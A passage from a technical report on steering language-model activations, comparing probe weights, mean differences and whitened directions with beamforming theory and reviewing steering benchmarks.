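Adding the whitened direction, (0.61, −0.32), which is the best probe, raises truthfulness by 0.85 and lowers formality by 0.40, a leakage of −0.47. Formality falls even though true texts tend to be formal in this example. As with the heartbeat filter, the negative weight is harmless when the vector is used to read the activation, but it shifts the activation when the vector is added.

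The pattern a₁ raises truthfulness by 1 and leaves formality unchanged, because r₂ᵀa₁ = 0 by construction. It is the zero-forcing direction for this pair of readouts, and the least-leakage formula approaches it as λ shrinks. The formula's direction has a leakage of −0.30 at λ = 1 and −0.05 at λ = 0.1. As λ grows, the direction approaches r₁, which has a leakage of −0.60. So the exact decoder r₁ reads truthfulness perfectly but leaks more than the whitened direction when used as a steering vector. Without the noise in the example, the whitened direction would equal r₁ up to scale and leak just as much.

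Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch". For example, if we record the second coordinate of h in units one-tenth the size, the second entry of every displacement becomes ten times larger, but the second entry of every readout must become ten times smaller to give the same score. A vector that served as both can then no longer do so. Sadeghi and Becker follow the same rule when they transfer directions between models. They transfer steering directions with a linear map fitted from one model's activations to the other's, but transfer probes with the transpose of a map fitted in the opposite direction.

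### If later layers read along the patterns

A network may not decode exactly. The simplest way to detect a pattern is to take the dot product of the activation with the pattern itself, and this works well if the patterns are nearly perpendicular. Suppose that later layers do this in the example even though the patterns are only 53 degrees apart:

r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

The mean difference now raises truthfulness by 1.3 and formality by 1.10, a leakage of +0.85. The whitened direction raises them by 0.61 and 0.11, a leakage of +0.18. The pattern raises them by 1 and 0.6, a leakage of +0.60. The whitened direction's leakage was large and negative before and is now the smallest of the three, while the pattern now affects formality too. The zero-forcing direction has also changed, to (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the new r₂.

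| Direction added | Leakage with exact decoders | Leakage with readouts along the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Loaded, λ = τ | −0.12 | +0.52 |
| Whitened direction | −0.47 | +0.18 |
| Pattern, a₁ | 0 | +0.60 |
| Capon's beamformer for a₁ | −0.79 | −0.35 |
| Exact decoder, (0.8, −0.6) | −0.60 | 0 |

The effect of diagonal loading also depends on the readouts. If later layers read with exact decoders, increasing λ from zero raises the leakage from −0.47 through zero to +0.50, so an intermediate λ is best. If they read along the patterns, the leakage rises from +0.18 to +0.85, so any loading makes it worse. A researcher can't find the best λ for steering by choosing the one that gives the most accurate probe.

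Radio engineers usually work in the second situation, because the same vector often describes a channel in both directions. Björnson and colleagues point out that the best receiving and transmitting weights then have the same form, and that the receiving weights for equally strong users are the ones that maximise the signal-to-leakage ratio. The same happens in the example if we balance the labels and let later layers read along the patterns. The within-class covariance becomes a₂a₂ᵀ + 0.1I, which is also the cost matrix for λ = 0.1, and half the mean difference becomes a₁, which is also the readout. The best probe is then the best steering vector for that λ, with a leakage of only +0.08.

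Whether probe weights make good steering vectors depends on whether the model reads and writes a feature along the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues use a single direction f for both. They build activations as weighted sums of such directions and take the dot product with f to measure how steering changes a feature. Their cost matrix best suits a model whose readouts lie along its patterns.

The mean difference has a positive leakage in both cases, for a simple reason. For any readout r,

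rᵀΔμ = (average of rᵀh over true texts) − (average of rᵀh over false texts).

Adding Δμ shifts each linear readout by the difference between its averages on the two groups of texts. If the model's linear readout of formality is higher on average for the true texts, steering with Δμ raises that readout, whatever the readout's direction. No similar rule holds for the whitened direction.

### Readouts at the final layer

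Finding the readouts at a middle layer takes experiments, but anyone with the model's weights can look them up at the last layer. There, each possible next token y has a fixed vector γ_y, which is a readout because the model computes the token's score as γ_yᵀh. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

Park and colleagues use these vectors to decide how to steer with a probe β. Among all the activations that give the probe a chosen score, they look for the one whose next-token distribution is closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Each small step v towards it solves

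(Cov(γ) + αI)v = β,

up to the length of the step. Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them.

This has the same form as the least-leakage direction. The covariance is a sum of outer products of readouts, with each token's probability as its priority. α corresponds to λ, and the probe replaces the target readout. The covariance subtracts the average token vector because raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities change as the activation moves, so Park and colleagues recompute the covariance at every step.

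The term αI is necessary because the model often puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Park and colleagues give the example of steering from male to female words when the only likely tokens are "father" and "uncle". The covariance then includes the difference between those two tokens but not the difference between "father" and "mother", so the equation has no solution without αI. With αI, the first steps spread the probability over more tokens until the covariance also includes the difference between "father" and "mother".

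They also prove that the method disturbs other features as little as possible if two conditions hold. First, the probe's score must completely determine the concept's probability. Second, every pair of words that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", must split its shared probability in the same proportion. Real models satisfy neither condition exactly, but in experiments by Park and colleagues, the method still disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding the probe did.

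### If nobody knows the readouts

In 2023 Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, argued that the mean difference is the best choice when the readouts are unknown. The argument starts with texts labelled for a concept such as truth. The labels may be flawed, perhaps because the annotators share a misconception. The model may also use its own concept, which correlates with truth but isn't identical to it. Belrose assumes that later layers read this internal concept linearly, as βᵀh plus a constant, and that the researcher doesn't know β.

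The next, weak premise is that the model's readout predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does. Belrose allows any convex loss for this comparison, as long as it never increases when the score of a true text rises or the score of a false text falls. The cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers meets these conditions.

It follows that βᵀΔμ is positive. If it weren't, the readout's average score on true texts would be no higher than its average on false ones. Replacing every score with its class average can't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because the scores of true texts rise or stay the same and those of false texts fall or stay the same. Every text now has the same score, so the original readout was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the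 premise. Belrose also proves the converse, that any β with βᵀΔμ > 0 can satisfy the premise if its scores are suitably rescaled and shifted by a constant.

The last step treats steering as a game in which the researcher chooses a unit vector u and an opponent then chooses the least favourable β that the premise allows. Adding u changes the readout by βᵀu. If u doesn't point along Δμ, the opponent can make this change negative. When u has a component v perpendicular to Δμ, the opponent can choose a β made mostly of −v, with just enough Δμ added to satisfy the premise, and steering along u then lowers the feature it was supposed to raise. If u does point along Δμ, every β that the premise allows gives a positive change, so the mean difference is optimal in the worst case.

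The example contains such an unfavourable readout, β = (0, 1), with which later layers use only the second coordinate. True texts average 0.4 on this coordinate and false ones −0.4, so the readout predicts truth better than a constant would. Adding the mean difference raises the readout, adding the pattern a₁ leaves it unchanged, and adding the whitened direction lowers it.

The theorem guarantees only the sign of the change. It sets no minimum size for the effect, because the opponent can make the component of β along Δμ arbitrarily small. The worst-case argument is also cautious, since training doesn't select a model's readouts adversarially.

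The bigger omission is leakage, since the theorem concerns a single readout and has no term for any other feature. The readout (0, 1) is the exact decoder for formality, apart from its length, and it satisfies the theorem's premise because formal texts are more often true. Raising this readout counts as success in Belrose's argument, because the model might be using it to represent truth, but as damage in the leakage formula. The mean difference raises every linear readout that predicts the label. This protects a researcher who is wrong about how the model represents the concept, but it also guarantees leakage into correlated features.

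Even if β were known, the argument would still not account for leakage. EleutherAI's post points out that the best edit of a given length would then be β itself. This is matched filtering, which with exact decoders has a leakage of −0.60 in the example.

### Filters that cancel their own signal

In the example, passing the isolated pattern a₁ and the covariance of the activations to Capon's formula gives a much worse direction than a₁ itself, with a leakage of −0.79 under exact decoding. The cause is a problem with correlated sources that radar and communications engineers have known about for decades.

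*Signal Cancellation Phenomena in Adaptive Antennas* (Widrow, Duvall et al., 1982) describes an extreme case. A minimum-variance array receives a pure tone from the direction it must pass at full strength, while a powerful jammer transmits at the same frequency from another direction. The array would normally reject the jammer, but it can make its output even smaller by letting in just enough of the jammer, with the right timing, to cancel the wanted tone. The output drops to zero, and the array still meets its constraint because it passed the tone at full strength before the jammer cancelled it.

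*Beamforming* (Van Veen and Buckley, 1988) explains that when the wanted signal is partially correlated with the interference, the array removes only the correlated portion of the signal. *Performance analysis of the optimum beamformer in the presence of correlated sources* (Reddy, Paulraj and Kailath, 1987) derives the size of this loss from the noise, the strengths of the sources and their correlation, and shows that the loss increases with the correlation.

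In the example, Capon's filter with the true a₁ and the total covariance gives the score y₁ − 0.35y₂ plus noise. Because the labels have a correlation of 0.5, the best linear prediction of y₂ from y₁ is 0.5y₁. Subtracting 0.35y₂ therefore removes about 0.18y₁, or 18% of the truthfulness signal. But the filter's output has a variance of about 1.01, compared with 1.16 for a filter that passes truthfulness at full strength and blocks formality.

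The loss grows with the correlation ρ. Without noise, a filter that passes y₁ at full strength can give y₂ any weight g, and the variance of its output is 1 + 2ρg + g². The variance is smallest at g = −ρ, where the filter removes a share ρ² of the wanted signal. The loss is 25% at a correlation of 0.5, 81% at 0.9, and 100% at 1, as in the jamming case. Noise reduces the loss in the example from 25% to 18%, because subtracting more formality would take larger weights and let more noise through.

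Reddy and colleagues analyse spatial smoothing, which gradually removes the correlation between the sources by averaging over shifted sections of the array. Shifting the coordinates of an activation would be meaningless because they have no spatial order, but a researcher can remove the correlation by balancing the labels. Using the within-class covariance also works in the example. Truthfulness is constant within each class, so the filter can't reduce the within-class variance by cancelling truthfulness, and the score becomes y₁ + 0.10y₂ plus noise. But neither remedy turns a filter into a good steering vector. If later layers decode exactly, someone who already knows a₁ should add a₁ itself.

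### Five predictions

Each of the following predictions depends on an assumption about the model or the data, and it can fail if the assumption is wrong.

1. The direction that reads a concept best will differ from the direction that steers it best. This assumes that later layers don't read features along their patterns. If they did, and the labels were balanced, the whitened direction would be the best for both. The prediction also needs the within-class variance to be larger in some directions than in others, because otherwise whitening leaves the mean difference unchanged.

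2. Steering with the mean difference will drag correlated features along. If true texts in the data tend to be formal, the steered model will become more formal. This assumes that the model's own readout of formality differs, on average, between the true and false texts, and that it responds roughly linearly to the push. It requires no assumption about the direction of that readout.

3. Steering with probe weights can push correlated features the opposite way. This assumes that later layers decode features almost exactly and that the patterns are less than 90 degrees apart. With little noise, the sign of the leakage depends on the angle between the patterns and not on the correlation between the labels. If later layers read along the patterns instead, the reversal may not happen.

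4. A researcher who knows the readouts can steer with less leakage than the mean difference or the probe weights allow. This assumes that the readouts are correct and stay nearly constant over the length of the push. Removing the leakage completely also requires a target readout that isn't a combination of the others. The prediction covers only the listed features, and a longer push may do more harm to the rest.

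5. Erasing the probe weights from the activations will leave information about the concept behind. EleutherAI's researchers proved that removing everything a linear probe could use to detect a two-way concept requires neutralising the mean difference, and EleutherAI later extended the worst-case argument to erasure. The prediction assumes that the probe weights and the mean difference point in different directions, so that projecting out the first leaves part of the second in place.

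## Estimating the covariance from too few examples

So far, every formula containing Σ_W⁻¹ has used the exact covariance matrix, but researchers have to estimate it, usually from too few labelled texts. Sadeghi and Becker computed their sentiment directions from 1,000 reviews, while an activation in their Llama model has 4,096 coordinates, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries. If a whitened direction steers badly, it may be because filters make poor steering vectors or just because the covariance estimate is poor.

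### Small eigenvalues and their inverses

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal axes. In an estimated covariance, the smallest is the variance along the direction in which the sample varies least, and among thousands of directions there will be some in which it varies little by chance. On average, the sample covariance therefore underestimates the smallest eigenvalue and overestimates the largest.

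Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space. With 8,192 independent Gaussian samples, the estimated eigenvalues run from about 0.09 to 2.9, according to a law that Marchenko and Pastur published in 1967. With 4,096 samples, the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. With 1,000 texts in two classes, at least 3,098 eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse.

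Whitening divides by these variances, so estimating a variance as 0.09 when it is really 1 makes the corresponding component of Δμ, including any random error in it, more than 11 times too large. The resulting direction can be mostly noise and still look excellent on the training texts, because those texts vary little along it.

The mean difference has sampling error too, but nothing magnifies it. With n texts split equally between the classes and N coordinates, the expected squared length of the error is 4Nτ/n, where τ is again the average within-class variance per coordinate. For 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, this is about 16τ. If the true mean difference has length 10√τ, the estimate typically points about 22 degrees away from it.

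### Two samples per coordinate

Radar engineers needed to know how quickly an array could adapt to changing noise. Older arrays adjusted their weights gradually, which was slow when the eigenvalues of the noise covariance differed widely. In *Rapid Convergence Rate in Adaptive Arrays*, Reed, Mallett and Brennan (1974) instead computed the weights directly from a sample covariance matrix and found that the speed of convergence no longer depended on the eigenvalues.

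Their measure of success, ρ, is the signal-to-noise ratio with the estimated weights divided by the ratio with ideal weights. For n samples and N sensors, Besson (2021), in *A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis*, gives its average as

E[ρ] = (n − N + 2) / (n + 1).

The average ρ reaches one half, a loss of 3 decibels, at n = 2N − 3, which is about 8,200 samples for 4,096 coordinates. Keeping the average loss to 10% takes about 41,000 samples. With only 4,096 samples, the average ρ is 0.0005. Radar signals are complex numbers, but the same derivation for real numbers gives the same average.

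For a probe, ρ is the fraction of the ideal probe's Fisher criterion that the estimated probe achieves. If the ideal probe separates the class averages by three standard deviations and the scores are Gaussian, its error rate is about 7%. The estimated probe's error rate is about 14% at ρ = 0.5, and at ρ = 0.0005 it is almost 49%, hardly better than guessing.

Cheng, Chen and Song (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training* that, when samples are plentiful, no rule can guarantee less than this loss for all covariances close to the true one, unless something is known about the covariance's structure. A loading level tuned to one covariance can beat the limit there, but may do worse on nearby covariances.

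Knowing the structure of the covariance greatly reduces the estimation loss. Cheng and colleagues simulate a line of 20 evenly spaced sensors with three interferers. The average loss is roughly 19/n for a method that assumes no structure, and 0.013/n for the best method that assumes uniform noise and exactly three point sources. That method relies on the geometry of the array, which has no equivalent in a language model.

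A weaker assumption is that the covariance consists of R strong directions plus weak, uniform noise. An engineer can then subtract the target pattern's components along the R strongest directions in the sample and use the remainder as the filter. Besson reports that this needs only about 2R samples for a 3-decibel loss, provided the strong directions stand far above the noise. Choosing R too small ruins the filter, but choosing it somewhat too large does much less harm. Liou and Musicus's *Cross Entropy Approximation of Structured Covariance Matrices* derives a related method that keeps the largest eigenvalues and replaces the others with their average. A researcher should plot the eigenvalues of the activation covariance before using either method, because a gradual decline with no gap gives no natural choice of R.

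### Tokens are not independent samples

The formula for ρ assumes independent samples from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the data the filter will later process. It also assumes that the engineer knows the target's pattern, but a probe's Δμ is an estimate. Besson shows that ρ falls when the samples are heavy-tailed or when an interferer appears only after training. A truthfulness probe trained on trivia questions could have the second problem when it is used on legal documents, where different features vary.

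Activations from the same text are correlated, because the model computes each one partly from the tokens before it, and all the tokens share a topic, an author and a style. A long text therefore provides fewer independent samples than it has tokens. A feature that stays constant within a text gets only one sample per text, however long the text is.

For example, 100 texts of 500 tokens each contain 50,000 tokens. If any two tokens from the same text have a correlation of 0.3 on a given coordinate, then for Gaussian data the estimated variance of that coordinate is as uncertain as if it came from 50,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.3²), or about 1,100, independent tokens. For the estimated mean, the equivalent number is only about 330, because the correlation is not squared. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why 50,000 tokens may fall well short of the 8,200 independent samples in the rule.

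### Self-nulling

A minimum-variance filter can also fail if the assumed pattern is slightly wrong, even when the covariance is exactly right. Lorenz and Boyd (2005) warn in *Robust Minimum Variance Beamforming* that the performance of Capon's method can "degrade catastrophically" after modest errors in the assumed array response. The constraint protects only the assumed pattern, so if the covariance includes variation from the target, the filter removes the real target along with the interference. Engineers call this self-nulling. Unlike the signal cancellation in the previous section, it doesn't require a correlated interferer.

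For example, suppose there is only one feature, with variance 1 and pattern (1, 0), and noise of variance 0.01 on each coordinate. The ideal filter is (1, 0), with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. If the estimated pattern is 10 degrees off, at (0.98, 0.17), Capon's formula with the total covariance gives the weights (0.25, 4.37). These weights pass the estimated pattern at full strength, as required, but they pass the real feature at only a quarter of its strength and magnify the noise on the second coordinate. The signal-to-noise ratio drops from 100 to 0.3.

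A covariance that contains only noise avoids the problem. In this example, it would give a filter along the assumed pattern and a ratio of 97. Vorobyov, Gershman and Luo (2003), in *Robust adaptive beamforming using worst-case performance optimization*, likewise attribute the sensitivity to training data that contain the target. They note that a small sample causes similar damage even when the pattern is exact. Besson's formula for that case divides ρ by 1 + (1 − ρ)S, where S is the ideal signal-to-noise ratio. If S is 10, a ρ of 0.5 becomes 0.08.

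Computing Δμ and the covariance from the same labelled texts avoids self-nulling, because the total and within-class covariances then give the same direction. Self-nulling can occur when Δμ and the covariance come from different texts. In a large unlabelled collection, truthfulness may vary along a slightly different direction from the labelled Δμ, and inverting that collection's covariance would then suppress the truthfulness signal.

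### Loading, worst-case design and shrinkage

Diagonal loading protects against both unstable inverses and self-nulling. In the example with 8,192 samples, the largest estimated eigenvalue is 34 times the smallest, although the true variances are equal. Adding λ = 1 to every eigenvalue reduces the ratio to 3.6. In the self-nulling example, adding λ = 1 to the diagonal of the covariance changes the weights to (0.96, 0.34) and brings the signal-to-noise ratio back up to 89.

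Loading works against self-nulling because cancelling a target that lies close to the assumed pattern takes large weights. Lorenz and Boyd describe loading as a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. Worst-case design arrives at the same penalty from a different starting point. Suppose the true pattern lies somewhere within a distance ε of the estimate â, and the filter must pass every such pattern at full strength or more. The least favourable pattern gives a response of wᵀâ − ε‖w‖, so the problem is

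minimise wᵀRw subject to wᵀâ − ε‖w‖ ≥ 1.

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives w ∝ (R + λI)⁻¹â, with λ determined by ε. Vorobyov and colleagues use this to calculate the loading from an assumed error size. Lorenz and Boyd also allow an ellipsoid of possible patterns, for errors that are larger in some directions than in others. They object to ordinary loading because it cannot use knowledge of how the error varies by direction, and because there is no clear way to choose its level.

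Statisticians usually describe the same operation as shrinkage, a weighted average of the estimated covariance and a multiple of the identity:

(1 − γ)Σ_W + γτI, with γ = λ/(λ + τ).

As Sadeghi and Becker note, λ = τ gives the two matrices equal weight. Ledoit and Wolf applied shrinkage to stock portfolios in *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, and *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation* (2009) shows how to choose γ to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. A γ chosen automatically in this way is a sensible starting point for a probe. It may not be the best value for reading, because minimising error in the matrix doesn't necessarily minimise error in its inverse, and it doesn't account for steering.

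### More coordinates than texts

When the sample covariance has no inverse, a common substitute is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the other directions. In 2004, Bickel and Levina proved that if Fisher's discriminant uses the pseudoinverse to separate two Gaussian classes, its worst-case error rate approaches 50% when the number of coordinates grows faster than the number of examples.

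They found that ignoring the correlations can work much better. Their classifier divides each coordinate of Δμ by that coordinate's own variance, which avoids inverting a full matrix. Its guarantee depends on how strong the correlations are. If the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 10 times the smallest, the classifier keeps at least 57% of the ideal distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations. At a ratio of 1,000, the guarantee falls to 6%. The guarantee may therefore be too weak to be useful for activations with many strongly correlated coordinates.

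Sadeghi and Becker use the loaded family w_λ instead, which exists for any λ above zero. It is tempting to assume that a very small λ gives something close to Fisher's discriminant. With fewer texts than coordinates, it doesn't. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors that span all the within-class deviations, the differences between each text's activation and its class average. Along each of these axes, the formula divides Δμ by the estimated variance plus λ. Everywhere else the estimated variance is zero, so it divides by λ alone. As λ approaches zero, the part outside the span becomes overwhelmingly larger, and the direction approaches

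(I − VVᵀ)Δμ,

the component of Δμ outside the span of the deviations.

For example, suppose activations have three coordinates, with the two true texts at (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) and the two false ones at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The mean difference is (2, 1, 1), and the texts deviate from their class means only along the first coordinate. The limit is therefore proportional to (0, 1, 1), which ignores the coordinate with the largest difference. Both true texts score exactly 2 and both false texts exactly 0. In any number of dimensions, the limit gives every training text in a class the same score. This perfect separation may not hold for new texts, because they will vary along directions that have zero variance in the training texts only because the sample is small.

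If some plane separates the classes, a trained logistic probe instead approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty on w shrinks, because w then grows without limit. For a long w, the loss from a text at distance m from the plane is approximately exp(−‖w‖m). If two texts are at distances 1.0 and 1.1, the nearer one contributes 2.7 times as much loss when w has length 10, and about 22,000 times as much when w has length 100. The loss then depends almost entirely on the nearest texts, so training moves the plane toward the position where they are as far from it as possible.

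The maximum-margin direction depends on a few borderline texts and not directly on the averages or the covariance, so replacing those texts can change it considerably. When there are far more coordinates than texts, every text may lie exactly on the margin, in which case this direction is the same as the small-λ limit.

### Choosing λ

The following procedure combines these results with the methods of Sadeghi and Becker.

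1. **Count the texts.** Compare the number of independent texts, not tokens, with twice the number of coordinates. If there are fewer, treat the unloaded inverse as unreliable even when the software returns one. Several answers to one question count as a group and should stay in the same part of any data split.

2. **Use unlabelled text only if it matches.** Labels are necessary for Δμ, but a larger unlabelled collection can supply the covariance. Its activations should come from the same layer, the same token position and the same kind of text. The concept should also vary along the labelled Δμ, because otherwise the total covariance isn't a valid substitute for Σ_W. Since Δμ always contains some sampling error, keep some loading to guard against self-nulling. As a check, compare wᵀΣw, the variance that the estimated covariance predicts for the probe score, with the within-class variance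 on held-out labelled texts. A much larger held-out variance means that the covariance is wrong or that the direction exploits chance.

3. **Scale λ by τ and sweep it.** A few coordinates with huge variances can dominate τ, so the sweep should be as wide as Sadeghi and Becker's, with its 13 values of λ and Δμ as the end point. Their most accurate probes had λ within a factor of about three of τ in the main experiments, but steering requires its own test.

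4. **Choose on one set and confirm on another.** Picking the best of 14 directions favours one that got lucky. For steering, Sadeghi and Becker choose λ on one held-out set and measure its advantage over Δμ on a second. They count it as a real gain only if it is at least 10% and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The choice should be repeated for each new model, layer and dataset.

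5. **Check that the direction is stable.** Split the labelled texts into two random halves, compute w_λ from each, and take the cosine between the results. Repeat this for several splits and every λ. Bootstrap samples, which a program draws from the texts with replacement, are an alternative, but any two of them share many texts and so make the direction look more stable than it is. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. A value of 0.2 is therefore not chance, but most of the direction still changes from one half to the other.

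Stability alone isn't enough to choose λ, because larger values usually give more stable directions. In the two-feature example, the mean difference would be nearly identical in every large sample, but it would include half the formality pattern each time.

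## Tests of probe weights against mean differences

Researchers first compared probe weights and mean differences as steering vectors in 2023, and the mean difference usually worked better. Those early comparisons didn't hold steering strength or side effects constant, so it was unclear how much of the advantage came from the direction itself. Later experiments controlled these factors better.

### The first comparisons

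Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered individual attention heads in LLaMA-7B. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens, and each layer adds the outputs of its heads to the activation. They paired the 817 questions of TruthfulQA with true and false answers and trained a separate probe for each head. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best probe classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. They then steered only the most accurate heads, adding

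ασθ

to each head's output at every generated token. Here θ is a direction of unit length, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength.

Li and colleagues tried three directions for θ, namely the probe weights, the mean difference and a direction that another method found without truth labels. Adding the probe weights is the same as taking one gradient step to raise the probe's own score, yet adding the mean difference made the model's answers more truthful than adding the probe weights did. They also measured how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text and used this to tune α, but they did not hold the change equal across directions.

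Because of the factor σ, the same α can also give pushes of different lengths. Probe weights tend to point away from directions in which activations vary a lot, so their σ is usually smaller than that of mean differences. In the two-feature example, σ is about 1.56 along the mean difference and 1.03 along the whitened direction, so at equal α the push along the mean difference is about 1.5 times as long.

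Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a truth direction works on new kinds of statement. They computed directions from simple statements about cities or numbers, then steered LLaMA-2 models as they judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In each cell below, the first number is for pushing false statements towards "true" and the second is for pushing true statements towards "false".

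| Training texts | 13B, logistic probe | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic probe | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
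| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

With the four sets of true and false statements, the mean difference had two to six times the effect of the probe weights in the 13-billion-parameter model. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the probe weights had a slightly larger effect at making true statements look false after training on cities. Both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy doesn't explain these results.

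Length might explain part of them. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For the mean difference, the scaled vector is Δμ itself. For a logistic probe with weights w, the scaled vector θ has to satisfy wᵀθ = wᵀΔμ, which gives it the length

‖θ‖ = ‖Δμ‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between w and Δμ. The probe's push is therefore always the shorter one. If cos φ were 0.4, it would be 40% as long as Δμ, and its component along Δμ would be only 16% as long. This scaling works against probe weights whenever the model responds mainly to movement along Δμ.

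A forum post from the same year, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, used pairs of sentences describing more and less pleasant experiences. It steered Llama-2-7b-chat with directions that were all scaled to the same length at a given layer. Logistic regression picked the more pleasant sentence most accurately, about 83% of the time, but its direction had a low cosine with all the others. In later layers, its direction was also significantly worse at changing the sentiment of the generated text, so the probe weights' disadvantage isn't only due to their length. Steering produced nonsense at the first layer, but at other layers the text stayed about as predictable as before.

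### Two larger benchmarks

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering on a much larger scale, using two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models and 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. For steering, another language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a response graded 0 on any of them scores zero overall.

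| Direction | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The mean difference and the probe weights detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering.

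The results for sparse autoencoders also differed between detection and steering. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which adds it back. Wu and colleagues used the encoder to detect and the decoder to steer. In this report's terms, the encoder direction is a filter and the decoder direction is an estimated pattern. Choosing features by how well they classified the training texts raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

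ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains a single direction for both detecting concepts and steering. Its detection did not differ significantly from that of the best methods. It steered far better than the mean difference, but less well than asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894. So the best direction for detection may differ from the best for steering, even though a third direction does both well. The mean difference is the best steering vector that researchers can compute from averages without training, but not necessarily the best overall.

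Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each method and concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions and reported results on the other half, so each direction was probably tested at a suitable strength. They did not compare the methods at equal levels of side effects. Side effects lower the score only if they make a response less fluent or less relevant, so a vector that made every answer more formal would not be penalized for it.

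In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared the mean difference with classifier weights and two directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, including refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference gave the wanted answer a higher average probability than any other direction did for every behaviour. For refusal, the average was 87.5% with the mean difference and 79.2% with the classifier weights. For coordination with other AI systems, it was 68.9% and 41.7%. The PCA directions stayed between 36% and 65%.

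PCA did badly because it finds directions of high variance. One of the two versions takes the difference between the activations for the wanted and unwanted answers to each question, then finds the direction in which these differences vary most. A steering vector should instead contain what the differences have in common. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, that vector would be the obvious one to add, but PCA could not find it because the differences would have no variance.

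Differences in steering strength complicate the comparison with the classifier. Im and Li set the length of the classifier's vector to the standard deviation of the activations along it, which made it much shorter than Δμ, although the two directions looked similar. They then chose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each method on a validation set. If the classifier's vector were a fifth as long as Δμ, even a multiplier of 3 would bring it to only 60% of Δμ's length.

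Other results from the same experiments suggest that the length of the vectors mattered. On questions that the model already answered in the wanted way, the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. When the model wrote free-form answers, with multipliers of +1 and −1, the classifier's vector did better on three of the seven behaviours. The mean difference moved the model further overall but did more damage where no steering was needed, and the two might have performed more similarly if compared at equal damage.

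Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is optimal in a certain sense. If h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the wanted and unwanted answers to the same question, the vector v that minimises

E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

is the average of h₊ − h₋. This is the general fact that an average minimises squared error, and it remains true if a cost matrix weights the errors. The theorem treats everything that differs between the two sets of answers as part of the target. In the two-feature example, it would choose the mean difference together with its half-portion of formality.

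### A sweep at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker designed their 2026 experiments so that no direction could gain an advantage by disturbing the model more than the others did. They tested the whole family w_λ, from strongly whitened directions to the mean difference, at one layer slightly before the middle in each of three models: LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested two concepts, using questions from TruthfulQA for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment.

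The truthfulness test measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. The sentiment test had the model continue a review from the words "Overall, the experience was", and compared the probability of eight positive words with that of eight negative ones.

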